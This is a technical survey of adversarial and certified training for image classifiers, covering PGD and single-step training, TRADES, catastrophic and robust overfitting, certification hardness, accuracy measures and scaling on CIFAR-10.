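# Adversarial Training and Certified Training: Scalability, Certified-Radius Objectives and Robustness to New Attacks

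## The robust training problem and two ways to approximate it

Robust training aims to produce classifiers whose answers stay the same when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Most of the work deals with neural networks that label images. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until it labels its training examples well on average, which offers little protection against someone who picks the most damaging change. There are two main remedies. Adversarial training attacks the network at each training step and fits it to the altered inputs that the attack finds. Certified training fits the network, wholly or in part, to a provable bound on its worst-case error or to a provable distance within which its answer cannot change. Both approximate the same optimisation problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, but adversarial training can underestimate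 the worst-case error while certified training can overestimate it.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that leading neural networks were vulnerable to such inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted the pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the model's error. Adding random noise to each pixel during training hardly helped. A neural network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.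 Random changes tend to cancel out in a weighted sum, while chosen ones add up, so a robust classifier has to be trained for the worst case rather than the average one.

The worst case depends on the perturbation set, which contains the altered inputs that an attacker may use, usually all points within a distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ norm measures an alteration by its largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, which combines the changes across all coordinates. Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each produces an alteration of ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size 0.1. For images, these sets only approximate the alterations that leave an image looking the same to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used ℓ∞ sets and named better notions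 of visual similarity as a task for later research. Robustness on one set does not by itself imply robustness to alterations outside it.

Mądry and colleagues also put the training problem into the form that later work has kept:

minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in Bε(x) of L(fθ(x′), y) ]

Here fθ is the network with parameters θ, x is an input with correct label y, Bε(x) is the perturbation set around x, L is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, whose value is called the worst-case loss at x, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation in the set can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to search.

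The same aim can also be stated in terms of how far an attacker must move an input to cause an error. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) defines the robust radius of a classifier at x as the distance from x to the nearest input that receives a different label, or zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. A classifier withstands attacks of size ε at x when its robust radius is at least ε. A certified radius is any proven lower bound on the robust radius. It can be much smaller than the robust radius, and zero is always a valid value.

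### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

Most of these networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. A ReLU is either active and passes z on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard linear program finds the worst input. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and argue that a general shortcut is unlikely.

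Katz and colleagues encode 3-SAT, a logic problem, as a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause consists of three variables or their negations. 3-SAT is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and none exists unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. The network computes each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which equals 1 if at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A final unit adds up the n clauses. Some input makes the output n exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, so a fast test for such an input would solve 3-SAT quickly.

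The original proof had gaps. A network's inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to keep them close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs the proof and shows that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

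The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a damaging input exists, whereas a robustness proof must show that none does, which is the complementary problem. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that this complementary problem is coNP-hard, even for networks with two layers and one output. The result holds for every input region that contains an open set, so choosing a simpler perturbation set does not remove the difficulty. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons and ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. In 2020, Zhai and colleagues knew of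 no hardness proof for the ℓ2 radius, though they thought it very likely that a hardness result holds.

All of these results concern worst-case networks, and the hard cases might depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network an adversary could pick, even if Gaussian noise then disturbs every weight. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

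Computing the exact worst-case loss is too slow to be practical for training. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex could need a few hours to verify a single input to a network of 300 hidden neurons. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but training on the exact loss would require running one on every example in every pass over the data.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Training methods therefore replace the worst-case loss with something cheaper. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, set out the two substitutes side by side:

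loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a certificate

The left-hand inequality holds because an attack returns one point in the perturbation set, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. The usual attack in training is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and projects the result back onto the perturbation set after each one. The right-hand inequality comes from a verifier, which computes a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each other class that provably holds for every point in the set. Computing the loss from these lower bounds gives a value at least as large as the worst-case loss.

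Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. A low value there shows only that this attack, run in this way, failed. The worst-case loss may still be high, because the network may have changed so that the attack misses high-loss points that still exist. De Palma and colleagues describe an extreme case in which networks trained against a one-step attack stay robust to that attack while their accuracy under PGD falls to about zero. The evidence for PGD is better. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

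Certified training can instead minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bound is low, the worst-case loss is low for every attack within the perturbation set, including attacks not yet invented. If the bound is high, the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose. Minimising the bound also favours networks that are easy to bound, and these can be worse classifiers. Some recent certified training methods mix the adversarial and upper-bound approximations, so their training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. They rely on a verifier after training to prove robustness.

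### A case in which both are exact

For a linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and offset b = −0.5 has the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and a positive score means class A. The input x = (0.6, 0.3) belongs to class A and has a score of 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is its margin, the amount by which an attacker must lower the score to reach the decision boundary.

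Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε, so the answer flips at ε = 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133. The factor 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for logistic regression this move, one step along the sign of the gradient, is the most damaging one allowed. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best move is straight against w, which reduces the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of w, √5 ≈ 2.236. The answer then flips at ε = 0.4/2.236 ≈ 0.179, when the input reaches (0.44, 0.38). *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) contains the corresponding formula for any norm.

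With an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1, the attack reaches (0.5, 0.4), where the margin is 0.1 and the logistic loss is 0.644, up from 0.513 at the original point. A certificate can be computed without a search. Since x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.4, the score is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. The attack's lower bound on the worst-case loss therefore equals the certificate's upper bound, so it makes no difference which one is used for training.

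A network with two ReLUs shows how an attack and a certificate can both miss the true worst case. The network has one input x, computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and has margin c − |x| for some constant c. The perturbation set runs from −1 to 0.5, so the worst case is x = −1, where |x| = 1. An attack that starts at a positive point and increases |x| in small steps stops at 0.5, because |x| first falls on the way to −1. A certificate that bounds each ReLU separately adds their maximums, 0.5 and 1, to get 1.5, although no single input makes both ReLUs positive. If c = 0.8, the attack finds a margin of 0.3 and the network appears robust, but x = −1 changes its prediction. If c = 1.2, the network is robust with a worst-case margin of 0.2, but the certificate's lower bound on the margin is −0.3, which is too loose to prove it.

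Deep networks make both errors worse. Their loss has many local maxima where an attack can stop, and each ReLU that could be in either state adds slack to a certificate. Weng and colleagues bound such a ReLU between two parallel lines, whereas a ReLU whose state is certain needs no approximation. On small networks, their certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact values but more than 10,000 times faster to compute. Certified training can work only because the slack depends on the network as well as the verifier, which lets training steer the weights towards networks on which a crude bound is nearly tight.

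### Three measures of accuracy

Three percentages describe a trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no point in the perturbation set changes the answer. For one classifier, one test set and one perturbation set, they must stand in this order:

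certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A proof of robustness rules out every attack within the perturbation set, so a certified input also withstands the attacks used in testing. The perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so an input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a failure under attack. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the tested attacks, but its exact value is usually unknown.

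*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training, shows how wide that interval can be. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 of the pixel range, a network trained against PGD had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, an empirical robust accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about zero. The zero is not evidence that attacks succeed, because the verifier ran out of time, certifying none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with a loss from interval bounds, scored 78.82%, 67.69% and 64.41% on the same three measures. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within about three points, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower. The true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network could be anything up to 72.41%.

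### Certificates with and without chance

Certificates also differ in the kind of proof behind them. A deterministic certificate is calculated from the network's weights and holds without exception. Complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time, produce deterministic certificates, as do faster methods that sometimes fail to prove a true statement. Other deterministic methods use the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. In the linear example, this constant is √5 for the ℓ2 norm, and dividing the margin of 0.4 by it again gives the exact radius of 0.179. For a deep network, the exact constant is itself NP-hard to compute, so certificates use an upper bound, and a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius.

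Other certificates hold only with high probability. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by the most frequent answer of a base model under Gaussian noise, and its certified radius depends on how frequent that answer is. We cannot compute this frequency exactly for a deep network, so we estimate it from samples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per input (Delattre and Cao, 2025, *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*). The resulting certificate has confidence 1 − α, where α bounds the chance that an unlucky draw of noise during certification makes the estimate too high and the radius too large. If the estimate is sound, no alteration within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer, so α is not the share of attacks that succeed. With α = 0.001, we expect at most one faulty certificate among 1,000 test inputs, so certified accuracy from smoothing has a small statistical error that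 deterministic certified accuracy does not.

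## Adversarial training with an inner attack

Each step of adversarial training runs an inner attack, which searches for a damaging input. The choice of attack affects both the speed and the reliability of training. A thorough attack makes training several times slower, but a faster one can stop finding damaging inputs partway through training while the training loss and clean accuracy still look normal.

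### PGD training step by step

Mądry and colleagues set the standard procedure. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each training step does the following to every image x in the batch:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ, with each coordinate uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the input, and move each coordinate of δ by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L).
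3. Project δ back onto the perturbation set, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss there.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7 on the 0–255 pixel scale. If a pixel starts with an offset of 5 and its gradient stays positive, the offset moves to 7 and then to 9, which the projection cuts to 8. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels of the allowed width of 16, so most pixels can reach the end of the range that the gradient points towards. The procedure doesn't need restarts within a batch because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

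Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the best attack changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss by showing that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

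Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. It was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, which takes about as much computation as the pass that updates the weights. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 11 times as much for a 10-step attack. Measured times are close to this estimate. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that 7-step training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a ratio of about 7 compared with the estimated 8. They note that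 for adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, one earlier group had used 53 GPUs and another 128.

### TRADES: a separate weight for stability

PGD training fits only the attacked inputs, and its loss contains no setting that says how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add one. They start from an identity:

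robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. Reducing the boundary error can increase the clean error, and vice versa. In the paper's toy example, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a clean error of 0%, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because an attack can't change its answer.

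Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ: E [ L(fθ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in Bε(x) of L(fθ(x), fθ(x′)) ]

The left term rewards the correct answer on the unaltered input. The right term penalises the largest change in the network's output that an attack can produce, whether or not the output was correct. A common measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for the original and attacked inputs, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The right term contains no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. The inner attack is PGD on this term. The difference is at its minimum at x, where the gradient is zero, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to x before starting the attack.

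The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In the toy example, a weight near zero gives the classifier that follows the labels, and a very large weight gives the constant one. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights. At a weight of 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and accuracy under PGD was 26.53%. At 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising the weight from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by more than a point and raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the task is easier.

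With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This comparison overstates the advantage of TRADES. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that plain PGD training gives the same robust accuracy when it stops at the right moment. TRADES is still distinctive for its adjustable weight, but it does not reduce the computation needed for training, since its inner attack also took ten steps on CIFAR-10.

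### Cheaper inner attacks

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training removes the separate attack passes. The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient with almost no extra computation. The method updates the network with the weight gradient and the perturbation with the input gradient at the same time. Because each backward pass gives only one attack step, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of passes over the dataset by m to keep the total number of backward passes constant. The final perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next. Each attack step is slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time.

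With m = 8 repeats, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training. The network reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for 7-step PGD training. Using fewer repeats weakened the attack during training, and with m = 2 the network reached 91.45% clean accuracy but only 33.92% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, free training took two days on four GPUs.

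Training with a single FGSM step requires two passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. Researchers had decided against FGSM as the inner attack because networks trained with it failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it can work if the step starts from a random point in the perturbation set. They compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using one GPU, one architecture and the same techniques for speeding up training. They tested the networks with PGD, taking 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

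| Inner attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
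| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe the single-step method as equal to PGD training, but their figures only partly support this, since the 7-step network is almost five points more robust. They also report reaching 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes instead of 80 hours. The single step accounts for a factor of only about 2.8, because 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes with the same fast learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic. An epoch took 105 seconds with seven steps and 25 seconds with one, close to the ratio of 4 expected from the number of passes through the network.

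Single-step training nevertheless produced real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with FGSM and with PGD, then used an exact solver to compute their true robustness at ε = 0.1. The solver verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained networks and 96.7% for the PGD-trained ones, so the good results did not depend on a weak test attack. The networks had to be small because the solver could not handle networks trained on harder datasets.

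*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which still takes two passes but changes where the attack step begins and ends. It draws noise from a range twice as wide as the perturbation set, from −2ε to 2ε, takes an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result. Clipping would often cancel the step. With ε = 8, suppose the noise on one pixel is 12 and the gradient is positive. The step raises the perturbation to 20, and clipping returns it to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given 8, so the step has no effect on that pixel. N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation and starts the attack from the augmented image. Some training points therefore lie as far as 3ε from the original image, outside the perturbation set that the network has to withstand.

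### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows of zeros in the table show the one-step failure that De Palma and colleagues describe and that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) notes that the collapse takes only a few epochs (passes over the training data), during which accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly. Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since both collapsed networks in the table scored above 85% on unaltered images.

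Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to training only at the corners of the perturbation set, which fits their results but cannot be the whole explanation. An FGSM step from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε up or down. A step of 2ε from a random start does the same after clipping, because 2ε is large enough to move any starting offset to the edge of the allowed range. A random start with a smaller step does reach the interior of the set, but de Jorge and colleagues found that it also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, even with the settings that Wong and colleagues had recommended. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it failed at 6/255.

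Local linearity gives a fuller explanation. As with the linear classifier earlier, one signed step finds the worst input if the loss is linear across the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues had already observed that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at small ε for this reason. As the loss becomes more curved, the step can overshoot the worst input. Let t be the distance moved along the attack direction as a fraction of ε, and suppose the loss is 4t(1 − t). The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the loss is zero again. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds a loss of 0.75 and then the peak of 1 at t = 0.5. If a network has this loss surface, FGSM finds zero loss, so the training loss does not penalize the peak. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of trained networks and found them distorted after FGSM training, with or without a random start,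 but not after N-FGSM.

The slopes at the two ends of this example, +4 and −4, point in opposite directions, which suggests a way to measure the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the input gradient at the original image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows as the two gradients diverge:

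penalty = 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ), with η drawn at random from the perturbation set

The penalty is zero when the gradients are parallel. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at larger ε and narrowed the gap to 10-step PGD training. Because the penalty contains gradients, minimizing it requires differentiating them. This made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone, losing much of the time saved by using a single step. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy with a third of the compute.

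Researchers disagree about why noise helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start mainly shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the attack inside the region where the loss is nearly linear. Shorter perturbations cannot explain why N-FGSM trains stably, because its perturbations are longer than those of the earlier method. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) proposes that training on noisy images directly reduces the network's sensitivity to random noise, and that gradient alignment is one measure of this sensitivity. In its experiments, added noise made the loss more linear, but three other common ways of varying training images (cutting out patches, pasting in patches from other images and blending images) did not.

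The collapse is easy to detect by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training. Wong and colleagues did this and stopped training when the accuracy fell. Stopping early rescued both failed versions in the table but left the networks half-trained. FGSM from the original image, for example, ended with 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy. An earlier warning is that the inner attack lowers the loss on some individual images when it should raise it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few of these images appear while the network is still robust. It adds a penalty on them and reports that this eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation.

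Other remedies alter the step size for each image, ignore coordinates where the gradient is very small, or start the attack from perturbations found earlier in training. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, ignoring small gradients consistently avoided the collapse but gave lower robust accuracy than N-FGSM or GradAlign, especially at large ε. De Palma and colleagues note that, even with noise, strong attacks still require an explicit regulariser. They also show that a certified training loss can prevent the collapse when tuned for that purpose.

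Recent work looks for a cause inside the network. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. On this view, the network learns to recognise the FGSM perturbation itself. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it shared between classes. This finding alone does not show whether the loss of shared features causes the collapse or results from it.

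### Robust overfitting

PGD training has its own failure, which develops more slowly and has a different cause. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error on attacked test images. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Further training kept lowering the loss on attacked training images, but the error on attacked test images rose to 51.4% by the end. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely behaves this way, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

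In catastrophic overfitting, the network resists one attack but fails against another, even on its own training images. In robust overfitting, the attack remains effective, but the network's robustness on training images does not carry over to new ones. A stronger inner attack therefore does not fix this problem. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting with PGD, TRADES and FGSM training, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, robust error rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5% at the end of training.

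Early stopping was the most effective remedy for robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues tested. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the robust-error curve but made its best value worse, and changing the size of the network did not remove the overfitting. Weight penalties and most forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only training with extra unlabelled images produced a more robust network, and only at some points in training. Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between methods. PGD training stopped early had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES and trained to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Their best values are slightly optimistic because they chose the stopping point on the test set. In practice, it would have to be chosen on separate validation images.

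### Where the cost gap stands

By 2026 the best single-step methods had nearly caught up with multi-step training on small images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares them under common conditions using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% robust accuracy in 7,027 seconds. Three single-step methods, LIET, FGSM-PGI and NuAT, came close to 50% or passed it in a third to a half of that time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LIET exceeded PGD training's robust accuracy of 19.77% in less than half the time.

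The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, plain PGD training scored 21.44% under AutoAttack in the same benchmark. Averaging the weights during training raised this to 26.90% and added about 4% to the training time. The single-step method FGSM-FUAP scored 25.95%, about a point below PGD training with averaging, and took 3,009 seconds against 7,015. Plain FGSM training took 2,072 seconds and scored 16.62%. Good single-step training takes noticeably longer than the two passes of plain FGSM, and in practice it is two to three times as fast as PGD training.

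Single-step training may be less stable than these averages suggest. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the signed step with one derived from a different norm and reaches 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM training. Its control uses an ordinary FGSM step but keeps the rest of the recipe, including N-FGSM's noise and lack of clipping. Two of the three control runs reached 49.34%, and the third suffered catastrophic overfitting. Anyone who uses a single-step method still has to check each run against PGD, though this takes little compute compared with attacking every batch many times.

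*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tunes pretrained image models with single-step FGSM and finds this more stable than training from scratch, particularly when fine-tuning changes only a small part of the network. At the usual perturbation limits (ε) of 4/255 and 8/255, FGSM and 7-step PGD produce similar perturbations, so FGSM is a good substitute that needs less compute. At larger ε, the perturbations differ more, and PGD training gives clearly higher accuracy.

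There is less evidence outside the usual ℓ∞ image benchmarks, but it points the same way. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It greatly narrows the gap between one-step and 20-step training with softened labels, a TRADES-style loss and N-FGSM's noise. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies adversarial training to networks that predict the outcomes of actions. Training with one FGSM step takes twice as many backward passes as ordinary training, while two and three PGD steps take three and four times as many. The PGD versions did not consistently beat the FGSM one.

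## How far adversarial training scales

Faster inner attacks cut the computation for adversarial training by a factor of two or three, but a bigger network and a bigger training set can increase it by far more. Whether a larger run is worthwhile depends on whether anyone can afford it, whether robustness keeps rising with compute, and whether robustness reaches a useful level. On CIFAR-10, the best-studied case, large runs are affordable and more compute still improves robustness, but so slowly that scale alone has no realistic chance of matching human performance.

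### Generated images on CIFAR-10

The usual CIFAR-10 test uses AutoAttack and limits perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under this attack. The table starts in 2020 because the first PGD-trained network, which had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, predates AutoAttack. All the networks in the table are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers at 16 times the basic width, and 267 million parameters.

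| Year | Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

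CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust overfitting sets in when a network trains on them too many times. The jump in 2021 came from adding images made by a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the standard measure of image quality here, from 3.17 to 1.97. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. People cannot see the difference, but it helped raise robust accuracy by more than four points. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain did not come from outside photographs.

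An epoch takes the same amount of compute with generated images because it still contains 50,000 images, about a fifth of them originals and the rest from the generated pool. Wang and colleagues report that adding generated images eliminates robust overfitting, which makes long training worthwhile. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.54% with 1 million generated images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with 5 million and 800 epochs, and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000 epochs. Data and training time increased together in these runs, so the five-point gain can't be attributed to either alone.

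Better generated images can replace a much larger number of worse ones. A smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, reached 63.35% with 1 million images from the newer generator, almost exactly what an earlier group achieved with 100 million images from the older one and five times as many epochs. Selection may explain some of this, because Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images and kept the 1 million that an ordinary classifier scored highest. On CIFAR-100, the method raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 34.64% to 42.67%. On Tiny ImageNet, the generator's training data mattered more. Images from a diffusion model trained on Tiny ImageNet alone gave 23.40%, and images from one trained on the full ImageNet gave 31.30%.

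Diffusion models can also help without supplying images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to bring its internal representations closer to those of a diffusion model, and reports that this gives consistent gains across several datasets.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

How much further could this go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. Their main formula is:

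loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E is a floor that remains even if both are infinite. B and E also depend on the FID, so worse images raise the floor and reduce what more data can achieve.

Training a network of size N on a dataset of size D takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations, compared with 6 × N × D for ordinary training of a language model. The factor is much larger because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in an image, and because the ten-step inner attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. For a given amount of compute and good images, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and D as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the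 network should therefore be three times as large and the dataset 3.3 times as large. A separate fit for the worst generator gives exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most extra compute should go into the network.

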